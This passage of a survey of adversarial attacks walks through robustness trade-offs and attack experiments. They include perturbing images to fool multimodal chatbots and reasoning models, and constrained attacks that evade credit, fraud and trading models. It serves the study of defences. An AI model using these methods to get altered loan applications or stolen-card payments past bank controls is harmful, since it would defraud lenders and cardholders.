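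This proves that the trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. In the example, even the strong clue is wrong 5% of the time, and the label stays the same when the attacker reverses all the other evidence. If the correct label depended only on the input and no permitted change could alter it, a perfect classifier would have 100% clean and robust accuracy. The best possible classifier therefore faces a trade-off only if some inputs leave the label uncertain or some attacks change the correct label.

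In a related reply in 2020, Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes in CIFAR-10 and other standard collections differ by more than twice the usual attack limit. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest image in the collection would therefore be accurate and robust on those images. This shows that such a classifier exists for those images, but not that training can find one that also works on new images.

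The training objective may account for some of the cost. A common version, called TRADES, minimises

ordinary loss + β × (difference between the outputs for x and x + d),

so a larger β buys stability at the expense of accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5. In 2022 Pang and colleagues argued that the usual definition of robustness asks for too much, because it requires the same output throughout the permitted region even where the true probabilities vary slightly.

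Progress on CIFAR-10 also suggests that much of the accuracy lost in early defences was avoidable. Between the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues and the current leader, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 75.28%. Bunzel found two defended models, in the L2 and ImageNet groups, that were about 0.4 points more accurate than their matched ordinary networks. This is weak evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy, since better training of the ordinary networks could easily reverse such a small difference. The theory does not rule out models that are both robust and fully accurate, but for now an owner should expect to lose some accuracy.

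### More computation at the time of use

Another defence is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In early 2025 Zaremba and colleagues reported that language models resisted many text attacks better when they did this. The benefit was much smaller for altered images, where the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust, because a less robust model misreads the image it is reasoning about. They tested this on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Three models that read both text and images chose a label for each photograph from 30 options, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning.

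| Adversarial training | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On the altered images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the two robust models. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images. The robust models also gained about as much on unaltered images, so reasoning seems to have improved their classification in general. The altered images were a fixed set from 2023, so the test did not involve an attacker who knew the defence.

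McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks with a very large perturbation limit of 64/255. They gave each model a sentence containing the correct answer and told it to trust that sentence. They increased computation only by repeating the sentence. With five repetitions, the average number of steps before the attack succeeded rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary one. This is a weak form of robustness if the attacker has the resources to run more steps. Some of the successful attacks on the robust model also visibly turned a football into a cube, so "cube" was arguably no longer the wrong answer.

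In a separate test, a model trained to reason at length benefited significantly from thousands of extra words of reasoning only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. So far, extra computation appears to work better alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

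## What has to be true for an attack on a financial model to pay

Researchers test image defences with limits such as 8/255 per pixel value, but these have no obvious meaning for a loan application. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector with two inputs, the payment amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A thief has no reason to care, because there is usually no human viewer to deceive. The thief gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector than by getting $200 past it.

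### Costs instead of distances

Kireev and colleagues replace the limit on size with a price for each change. The cost of an attack is the sum of the prices of all the altered columns, and the attack is worth making if

gain − cost ≥ τ,

where the gain is what the attacker receives and τ is the smallest acceptable profit. For card payments, they assume that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of card $20. Changing all three would make sense for a fraudulent payment of $200, but not for one of $10.

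The cost of changing a model's input can be far from proportional to the size of the change, which is what a norm measures. In credit piggybacking, someone with a good credit record shares it with a buyer for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the buyer's score and a perfect score of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. These prices are rough guesses, but a defender needs only a lower bound, because a model that withstands an attacker at low prices also withstands one who has to pay more for the same changes.

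The same cost model treats the columns as independent, but in real records they often depend on each other. Suppose an applicant owes $20,000 and claims an income of $50,000 instead of $40,000. The debt-to-income ratio must then fall from 0.5 to 0.4. An attack that lowers only the ratio produces an impossible record, which a simple check would catch. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules elsewhere in finance: company accounts must balance, and orders on an exchange come in whole numbers and use up capital. A record can also obey every rule and still look implausible, like a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Plausibility matters even more for news and social media posts, because an altered story may have to convince readers as well as change a model's output.

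A perturbation is therefore feasible if the attacker can afford it, it follows the rules that relate the columns to one another, and it does not look suspicious to anyone who checks.

### The record and the thing behind it

A model receives only a feature vector, which is a list of numbers computed from a real object. If z is the object and φ is the procedure that computes the numbers, the model's input is x = φ(z). An attack in feature space changes x directly, while an attack in problem space has to change z, which may be a program, a payment or a set of market orders.

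For a digital image the two are almost the same, because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Malware detection is the best-studied case where they differ. A detector might record which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains, but many different apps give the same list, and some lists belong to no working app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe what happens when an attacker tries to produce a chosen change δ:

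φ(altered object) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for side effects. Adding a piece of code to trigger one feature may bring in other features that the code needs in order to run, and these can help or hurt the attack.

They list four things an attacker must specify: what can be changed, what the object must still do afterwards, how it will look to a human inspector, and which automatic clean-up steps it must survive. For a fraudulent payment, these are which details the thief can alter, whether the money still arrives, whether an investigator would find the payment odd, and whether the bank's data processing would undo the changes.

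Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack obeys the same constraints on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features exactly, as with a digital image. So a proof that no permitted change to a record alters the decision would rule out a real attack, but finding a permitted change that alters the decision does not show that anyone could make that change in practice.

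Researchers tested a real attack by taking malicious Android apps that a linear classifier called DREBIN had detected and inserting working code from harmless apps. The inserted code never ran, because it sat behind a condition that was always false but hard for an automatic analysis to recognise as false. The attack evaded DREBIN with every app that the researchers' software could alter without crashing, and modifying an app's code usually took under 100 seconds. It also evaded a hardened version of DREBIN that forces attackers to change more features. The apps altered to evade the hardened version differed little in size and other statistics from those made for the original, so counting changed features had exaggerated the protection.

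The attackers' full knowledge of the classifier made this a favourable case for them. But the experiment shows that feature-space tests can mislead, either by including changes that nobody could make or by treating a change as difficult when it is easy in practice. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for the same reason that attacks on real objects give the accurate picture of the threat.

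### Few inputs, large changes

Financial models often have far fewer inputs than image models. A chosen perturbation moves a linear score more than random noise does, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. That factor is 388 for a full-size photograph, about 4 for a credit model with 17 inputs, and about 7 for the model in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018), which predicts loan grades from 50 inputs. Tiny changes spread across every input are therefore much less dangerous to these financial models than to image models.

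However, an attacker doesn't have to keep the changes tiny. Suppose each of the 17 inputs has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.3. Moving every input by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.51, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by 0.12. Moving a single input by 2 shifts the score by 0.60, more than moving all 17 by 0.1. If that input is the type of device, changing it might cost the attacker ten cents.

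Trial and error also works better when a model has few inputs. An attacker with only a few columns to alter may find a useful change without computing a gradient.

### Three loan applicants

By definition, an adversarial example leaves the correct answer unchanged. Suppose a lending model correctly refuses three applicants, each of whom would fail to repay. All three then change something, and the model approves them.

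An applicant who earns $40,000 claims to earn $60,000. The claim doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay, so the application is an adversarial example if we state the limit as a cost. A better model could recognise the altered panda, because the photograph still contains everything needed to do so. But the false application may be identical to an honest one from someone who does earn $60,000, and no model could then tell them apart, so checking a payslip would help more than adversarial training.

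Another applicant buys $3,000 of furniture before applying and splits the purchase across three credit cards, so that no card is close to its limit. Every entry in the record is true, but the total debt and the risk are the same as if the applicant had used one card. If the model approves the application because it relies on how full the fullest card is, this is also an adversarial example. It is much closer to the image case, because the evidence is still in the record and a model that added up the balances could use it.

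The last applicant spends a year paying off debt and can now afford the loan. The correct answer has changed, so the model is right to approve, and the new record is not an adversarial example, however much it differs from the old one. Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, because any feasible and affordable evasion is a threat. Dropping it is reasonable for payment fraud, where a stolen card remains stolen whatever device the thief uses, but in lending it would classify someone who has honestly become a better risk as an attacker.

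A lender can't know whether an applicant will repay when it decides on the loan, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) therefore treats the problem as causal and considers what would have happened to the same person if they had changed these details. A change counts as improvement if it raises the real chance of repayment, and as gaming if it affects only the prediction.

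### When applicants respond to the rules

Economists and computer scientists study such responses under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which leads parents to fill the attic with unread books.

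"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" who knows it decides whether to change the input. The Contestant receives −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes the input only if getting accepted costs less than 2. This potential gain limits the size of the change, so the game sets no norm bound.

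Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a financial score of at least 50. Applicants can raise their score by one point for $100 without becoming any safer, and approval is worth $1,000 to them. If the lender sets the threshold at 50, everyone who starts above 40 can profitably reach it. If the lender sets it at 60, only those who start above 50 can, so nearly all the decisions are correct. But a good applicant who starts at 55 must then spend $500 on cosmetic changes to get a loan they would have gotten without any at a threshold of 50.

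Hardt and colleagues give efficient ways to learn such classifiers when the cost depends on a simple comparison of the starting and end points, as it does here. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a locally optimal classifier is also intractable, under a standard complexity assumption.

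The game fits the applicant who splits a purchase but not the one who pays off debt, because it judges each decision by the Contestant's original input. Approving someone who has really improved would therefore count as an error. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states the underlying assumption that, in this setting, changing the inputs never changes the outcome. A lender who wants to reward improvement needs to know which changes reduce defaults. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites earlier work showing that this requires solving a causal inference problem. Data on past borrowers may show that people with low card balances repay more often, without showing that lowering a balance makes anyone more likely to repay.

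### Five premises

Adversarial examples are only one way to attack a financial model. Zeng and colleagues divide attacks on financial AI into 17 types. Six corrupt a model during training, through its data or through the updates that institutions share when they train a model together. Four alter the inputs of a finished model. Another four plant instructions for language models, and three use deepfakes to defeat identity checks. The survey is useful for identifying where attacks could enter, but an attack's inclusion does not mean that it would be profitable. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary data make results hard to reproduce and that many researchers test defences on simplified benchmarks.

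Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should offer at least one convincing real scenario for it. For a profitable attack on the inputs of a financial model, such a scenario needs five premises:

1. The attacker can influence the inputs.
2. The attacker can learn enough about the model to choose a useful change.
3. A feasible perturbation changes the decision.
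4. The changed decision earns more than the change costs.
5. Nobody stops the attacker first.

All five conditions must hold for the same attack on the same system. An experiment that alters rows in a public dataset mainly tests whether the decision can change, and often assumes the other four.

The easiest premise to check is that the attacker can influence the model's inputs. Checking it means finding out who supplies and verifies each column's values. A loan applicant states their own income, but the credit bureau writes the credit report. A trader can't simply set a price but can place orders that may move it. The premise fails if the attacker can't affect any column that matters, even indirectly.

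The attacker must also be able to learn enough about the model, which is harder to establish. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak protection in credit scoring, because details leak and outsiders can learn from the model's decisions. But three of the four types of input attack in the survey by Zeng and colleagues mostly assume white-box access, which an outsider rarely has. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* used a stand-in for the lending platform LendingClub's proprietary model, so its attacks matter to LendingClub only if they transfer to the real one. A successful attack by someone with only an ordinary customer's access would be good evidence that an attacker can learn enough. Finding that each attempt is expensive and reveals little would be evidence against it.

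The rarity of gradient attacks in practice is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot normally query an intrusion detector. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, which is most promising when there are few inputs.

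To show that a feasible perturbation changes the decision, a tester should submit a real altered object, such as a complete application, to the whole system. Sometimes a tester can also prove that no feasible perturbation changes the decision, which is rarely possible for images. If a thief can choose among 2 types of device, 60 email providers and 4 types of card, there are only 480 versions of each payment. The bank can test them all, and if none changes the decision, the thief cannot get that payment past the model by altering those three fields.

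The profit from an attack depends on how much the changed decision is worth to the attacker. Kireev and colleagues report an average profit of $125 per attack on one fraud model, but they count the whole payment as gain and average only over successful attacks. In lending, *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* reports that interest differs by 2–5% between neighbouring loan grades. Moving up one grade would therefore save about $200 to $500 in the first year of a $10,000 loan, less than the $1,000 that Kireev and colleagues assume it costs to forge a document. An attacker who never intends to repay gains far more from getting the loan.

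The attack must also be better than the alternatives. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have other methods, and a stolen identity may be cheaper than a carefully altered record. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks. Among its reasons to doubt the risk are that some of these attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others without malice. Recorded losses would support this premise much more strongly than another successful experiment.

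Finally, a bank can still stop an attack that fools its model by blocking the card, reversing the payment or checking the documents. Retraining may also remove the weakness before the attacker can use it many times. Suppose a false application costs $100 to prepare and brings in $5,000 if it succeeds, while getting caught costs the applicant $20,000. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected profit is $2,400. With a 30% chance, the applicant can expect to lose $2,600, even if the model is just as easy to fool.

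## Credit scoring and fraud detection

Experiments on credit and payment data have given very different results, largely because researchers allow their attackers very different changes.

### Attacks that treat columns like pixels

*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* used 421,095 loan applications to LendingClub in 2015. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the grade the platform had given each applicant, from A (the cheapest loans) to G. The network was right for 94.46% of test applications. They then attacked the network by changing values in the 44 numerical columns. An average change of 1.3% per column made it misclassify 95% of the applications.

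This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The 44 columns include FICO credit scores, which applicants cannot simply rewrite. Any change of grade also counts as a success. In the one altered application the paper prints, changes of up to 4% in three columns move the applicant from grade A to grade B, which would make the loan more expensive. LendingClub's own algorithm assigned the grades, so the correct grade might have changed with the inputs.

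A more realistic attack changed only the loan-to-income ratio, or that ratio and one other column. The researchers chose these columns by trying each column in turn, without computing gradients, and small changes still moved applicants to a different grade. As a defence, they trained the network on several attacks, giving more weight to whichever one it handled worst. Accuracy under the worst attack rose from 50% to 70%, but all the attacks came from a fixed list, so a new attack might be more effective.

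*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) examines how such errors affect a lender's risk figures. The model was a small neural network trained on a credit default dataset. The attacker knew its parameters and could change each unlocked column by 0.05 after scaling, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Each column had its own limits, but no rule kept the columns consistent with one another.

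| Measure | Meaning | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Calibration error | Average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | Sum over all loans of default probability × share lost × amount owed | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Value at risk | Loss that the portfolio stays within 95% of the time | 37,376 | 38,141 |
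| Expected shortfall | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 53,814 | 54,192 |

The attack does not change borrowers' real chances of repaying, so expected loss presumably rises by 5% because the attack raises the model's forecasts of default on balance. The increase is not money that attackers took from the bank. Applicants who want loans would try to lower those forecasts, which would reduce the calculated loss even though the bank was approving riskier loans.

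Adversarial training cut the calibration error under attack to about 0.03 but raised the AUC only from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack. Baviskar presents the method as suitable for fraud detection too, but demonstrates it only on the credit data.

### One loan record and its rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, let the tester write down the rules a record must obey and then build them into the attack. For LendingClub's loans they listed 19 fixed columns, 94 upper or lower limits and 10 relations between columns. One relation gives the monthly instalment for a loan of L at monthly interest rate R over T months:

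instalment = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

Suppose a simple model refuses any applicant whose instalment is above $300. The table shows a refused application, the same record after an attack that ignores the rules, and the record after a repair step.

| Column | Original | Attacked | Repaired | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $9,400 | $9,400 | The applicant chooses it |
| Term in months | 36 | 38.2 | 36 | Only 36 or 60 |
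| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 0.9% | 1% | The lender sets it |
| Existing credit accounts | 7 | 6.4 | 7 | A whole number from the credit bureau |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $290.00 | $312.21 | Must match the formula |

The model approves the attacked record, but no such loan could exist. Repairing the record makes it valid but raises the instalment back above $300, so the model rejects it.

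A constrained attack takes the rules into account while it searches. It turns each rule into a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far off the record is. A term of 38.2 months is 2.2 months from the nearest permitted value. With the rate and term restored, an instalment of $290 is $22.21 away from the formula. (In practice the columns are scaled first, so that months and dollars are comparable.) The attack then maximises

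loss(x + d, y) − the sum of the penalties,

and it can repair calculated columns after every step.

The other approach is a genetic search, which keeps a collection of altered records, combines them and changes them at random. It favours records that come closer to fooling the model, differ little from the original and break fewer rules. Such a search could try a term of 60 months, a large but permitted change. At that term, the instalment falls to $222.44 and the model approves the loan. Whether this is an adversarial example depends on whether the longer term really makes repayment more likely, which the rules cannot determine.

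Some of these rules hinder the attack algorithm more than they hinder a real applicant. If an applicant asks for $9,400, the lender's software calculates the matching instalment. The real obstacle for applicants is the columns they cannot influence. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) add in *TabularBench* that lenders often calculate further columns in secret, so an attacker may not know what else a change will affect.

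### How the rules affect success

BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, let researchers test the model that decides whether its customers may overdraw their accounts. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues describe the model as a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees that vote. It had processed more than 400,000 requests and was 80% accurate on test data. The attacker could change 16 of the 46 columns in each request.

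An existing attack on decision trees changed the decision for 75% of requests, but every altered request broke the rules for a valid request. The researchers' genetic search produced about 13,000 valid examples, starting from 8.45% of the real overdrafts. After the researchers retrained the model on these examples, the same search failed. The search used the model's scores, which a customer would not see. But a customer who found a working change would not also have to fool an employee, because the bank sent only refused requests to its staff.

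On the LendingClub data, Simonetto and colleagues measured separately how often each attack fooled the model and how often it obeyed the rules.

| Model | Attack | Fools the model | Obeys the rules | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Ordinary PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | PGD with penalties and repair | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% |
| Neural network | Genetic search | 99.90% | 100% | 97.48% |
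| Random forest | Ordinary attack on trees | 11.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | Genetic search | 61.84% | 99.98% | 41.51% |

Enforcing the rules stops an attack that ignores them but may do little against one designed to satisfy them. Retraining also helped much less here than at the bank. The genetic search still succeeded on 85.20% of applications after retraining.

Gradient attacks had performed poorly partly because of flaws in the method. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) added an automatic step size, momentum and better repair. One network's accuracy on loan data stayed at 68.3% under the old attack but fell to 0.2% under the new one. The paper's combined attack, CAA, runs the new gradient attack first, then uses the slower genetic search on the records where the first attack fails.

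*TabularBench* applies CAA to more than 200 neural networks. Its credit data consist of 1.2 million LendingClub loans, and borrowers failed to repay about 20% of them. The attacker tries to make these bad loans look safe. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each network correctly identifies.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
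|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before any attack, the five networks look almost equally good. Under the CAA attack, STG still recognises most bad loans, while RLN recognises none. Adversarial training works very well for two networks but ruins two others, including TabNet, which then classifies every bad loan as safe.

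These percentages leave out the borrowers who would have repaid. A model that refused everyone would score 100 in every column, so a lender would also need to know how many good applicants each network rejects. The attack limit, an L2 length of 0.5, is also generous. If input columns run from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 study, an attacker could change one of them by half its range. According to *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), most studies of this kind assume that economic conditions do not affect how easy a model is to fool.

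### Models without a useful gradient

Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the columns, and the results select one of the tree's fixed numbers. The model adds up the selected numbers from all its trees. ("Gradient" refers to how training chooses the next tree.) A small change in income usually leaves every test result the same, so the score doesn't change and its gradient is zero. When income crosses a threshold, the score jumps. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow, just as with a model that rounds its inputs.

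Attackers have other ways to find the jumps. Papernot and colleagues' method goes through the trees' questions and tries to reverse individual answers until the decision changes. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the whole model into conditions for a solver, which can in principle find an adversarial example whenever one exists but can be very slow. When Ghamizi and colleagues tried this with simple rules on a public credit dataset with half as many columns as the bank's, the solver found no valid example in 20 hours. Genetic search needs only the model's scores. Maxime Cordy, who worked on several of these studies, explains in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that it can also include the rules directly, whereas a gradient attack needs a differentiable loss.

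The same structure makes it possible to prove that some attacks cannot succeed. Suppose a model has two trees and refuses an applicant if the trees' outputs add up to more than 0. The first tree gives 0.4 for an income below $40,000 and −0.2 otherwise. The second gives 0.3 if the applicant uses more than half of their credit limit and −0.1 otherwise. An applicant who earns $36,000 and uses 60% of the limit scores 0.7. If an attacker can raise the income by at most $6,000 and lower the credit use by at most 5 percentage points, the first tree could give either number, but the second must still give 0.3. The lowest possible total is 0.1, so no permitted change will get the application approved.

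This calculation is quick even for hundreds of trees, but it may combine contradictory answers, such as an income below $30,000 in one tree and above $40,000 in another. The proof can then fail even though the model is safe. An exact proof must check which answers are compatible, and the number of combinations can become enormous. The Luxembourg bank's 500 trees had up to eight levels of questions, so each could have 256 endpoints. A proof that ignores the rules between columns is still valid when those rules apply, because they only reduce the attacker's options. But no such proof helps if applicants can claim any income.

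Lenders can use attack methods to check their own models. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) draws on adversarial machine learning to propose new ways of validating credit scorecards. Hashemi and Fathi worked at Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many artificial tables. A lender gives it past loans with their outcomes, called the context, along with a new application, and it predicts the new loan's outcome without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the LendingClub data. The table again shows the percentage of bad loans recognised. For the last column, the researchers made adversarial examples on the neural network VIME and tried them on the other models.

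| Model | No attack | CAA on the model itself | Examples made on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 |

The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost. The last column also shows that having no gradient does little to protect the tree models. Adversarial examples made on VIME worked as well as a direct search against XGBoost, and far better than one against the random forest. The random forest's 27.5% therefore reflects a weak attack, as does the apparent robustness of image models with masked gradients.

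Foundation models could be convenient surrogates because they need little data, but they were not the most effective here. XGBoost still detected 32.7% of bad loans when attacked with examples made on TabPFNv2, three times the share it detected with examples made on VIME.

Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and replaces the loans in its context with attacked versions, still labelled with the correct outcomes. This raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to 41.2%. They report 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, whereas *TabularBench* reports 12.1% for the same design, so the details of training evidently matter a lot. The 81.5% is also higher than the 66.0% of bad loans that an ordinary STG recognises without any attack, which suggests that the adversarially trained network classifies more loans as bad, probably including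 some good ones.

### Sequences of card transactions

Some banks use networks that read a client's card history, which lists each transaction's merchant category, amount and time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that predict a client's age group (on two datasets), whether the client will leave the bank, and whether the client will default on a loan, but none that detect fraud.

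The researchers trained the target on 65% of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the rest. In their more realistic attacks, the attacker could only add transactions to the end of the history. The table shows how often one gradient-based attack of this kind changed the prediction.

| Prediction | Transactions added | White-box | Surrogate of the same design | Surrogate of a different design |
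|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age, second dataset | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Leaving the bank | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

(The target in the last column is also a different type of network from the one in the other two.)

A few extra transactions can therefore be enough to change a model's prediction, even in the default data, where histories average 268 transactions. But Fursov and colleagues overstate this when they write that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time. Surrogate attacks that added two transactions reached that rate only on the second age dataset, where the best attack changed 88% of predictions. The figures also include changes in either direction, while a borrower benefits only if "will default" becomes "will repay".

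The added transactions could be small. The researchers added a single transaction and varied the limit on its amount from 300 to 100,000. The attack's success did not consistently depend on the limit, because the network relied mainly on the merchant category.

Retraining on about 15,000 adversarial examples made one of the age models robust to most of the attacks. A separate detector was 97% to 100% accurate at recognising histories with added transactions, probably because the gradient-based attack kept using the same few unusual merchant categories. However, half of the histories in this test were attacked. If only one in 10,000 were, a detector with 99% accuracy would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. The attacker also did not try to evade the detector.

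### What a borrower can change and learn

A borrower chooses the loan amount and term, decides what to buy before applying, and states an income, which the lender can check. The lender and other institutions control much of the other data, including 30 of the 46 columns at the Luxembourg bank. The first premise, that the borrower can influence the inputs, therefore holds for some columns.

The second premise, that a borrower can learn enough about the model, is much weaker. The genetic search in *TabularBench* creates 100 new versions of a record in each of 100 rounds and receives the model's score for all 10,000. A borrower can make perhaps a handful of applications before the differences between them look suspicious. From each one, the borrower learns whether the lender approved the loan, perhaps the interest rate, and sometimes the reason for a refusal.

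An attacker with a surrogate model would not need to submit repeated applications. LendingClub's loan records are public. When Djilani and colleagues used one foundation model to attack another of the same kind, the attack worked even better with other LendingClub loans as context than with the target's own context. But an attacker would rarely have such data from an ordinary bank, and would still have to guess which columns the lender calculates internally. The effort makes more sense for someone who prepares applications for many people than for a single borrower.

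The third premise, that a feasible change alters the decision, has the best support. Constrained attacks succeed against most undefended models on public loan data, and one succeeded on 8.45% of overdrafts in a bank's real system. Both results assume an attacker who can see scores or gradients, so an ordinary borrower would probably succeed less often. None of these studies submitted an altered application to a working lender.

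### What a card thief can change and learn

Someone with a stolen card chooses the amount, place and time of each payment, and can change some details of the device. The thief cannot change the cardholder's earlier transactions, and a payment that fits them badly may look suspicious whatever else the thief changes. Adding small purchases to the history is also harder for a thief than for a borrower, because the fraud model checks each of those purchases too.

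The thief can learn more by trial and error. Having many stolen cards allows many attempts, and if one bank issued the cards, the same model probably scores them all, so what the thief learns from one card may help with the next. The answer usually comes within seconds, but it is only a yes or a no, and a refusal may have nothing to do with the model, for instance if the owner has already cancelled the card. A refusal may also lead the bank to block the card, so the thief risks losing a card with each failed attempt. Even so, the thief has only a few columns to vary, so the second premise is more plausible here than for a borrower.

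There is less evidence that such changes would alter the decision. In the most direct test, Kireev and colleagues found that attacks on a fraud model were profitable at prices they had assumed. The transaction study did not include fraud, and attacks that work against a model that predicts age or default may not work against one that a bank keeps retraining on new fraud cases.

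## Trading models that read prices and orders

A trading model reads mostly public data, which any trader can add to by placing an order, whereas a loan applicant can change a few columns of a private record.

An order book lists the price and quantity of each outstanding limit order for an asset. A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. If the highest buy price is $9.00 and the lowest sell price is $9.01, nothing trades until somebody accepts one of them. The mid-price is the average of the two, $9.005. A price-prediction model reads recent snapshots of the book and estimates whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same. A separate trading rule turns that estimate into an order, for example by buying when the predicted rise is larger than the cost of trading. An attacker who changes the prediction therefore may not change the trade.

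### Orders as perturbations

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested what an attacker could do by placing orders. They trained models on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Each model reads 60 seconds of the order book, in 6,000 snapshots, and predicts the price movement over the next ten seconds. The models do not see the whole book. Each snapshot is reduced to one number, the size-weighted average of the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices:

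average = sum of (price × number of shares) / total number of shares.

Suppose a smaller order book contains buy orders for 400 shares at $9.00 and 600 at $8.99, and sell orders for 500 shares at $9.01 and 500 at $9.02. The average price, weighted by order size, is $9.0045. If an attacker offers another 500 shares at $9.02, the average rises to $9.0076, although nobody has traded and the best buy and sell prices are the same.

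The attacker can add whole shares at the listed prices but cannot change the prices. Orders stay in the book, so the simulation carries each one forward into every later snapshot that shows its price. When the historical data record a trade at that price, the simulation treats the order as filled and removes it. For example, an offer placed at $9.02 in second 10 would stay until second 40 if the next trade at $9.02 happened then. Everything else replays as it happened in 2019.

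The attack follows the gradient of the model's loss back through this simulation to the orders. It stops when the model's prediction is wrong or the orders' total value reaches $100,000. In the table, the deep network has four hidden layers, and the LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what it has read. The last column gives the average value of the orders in successful attacks.

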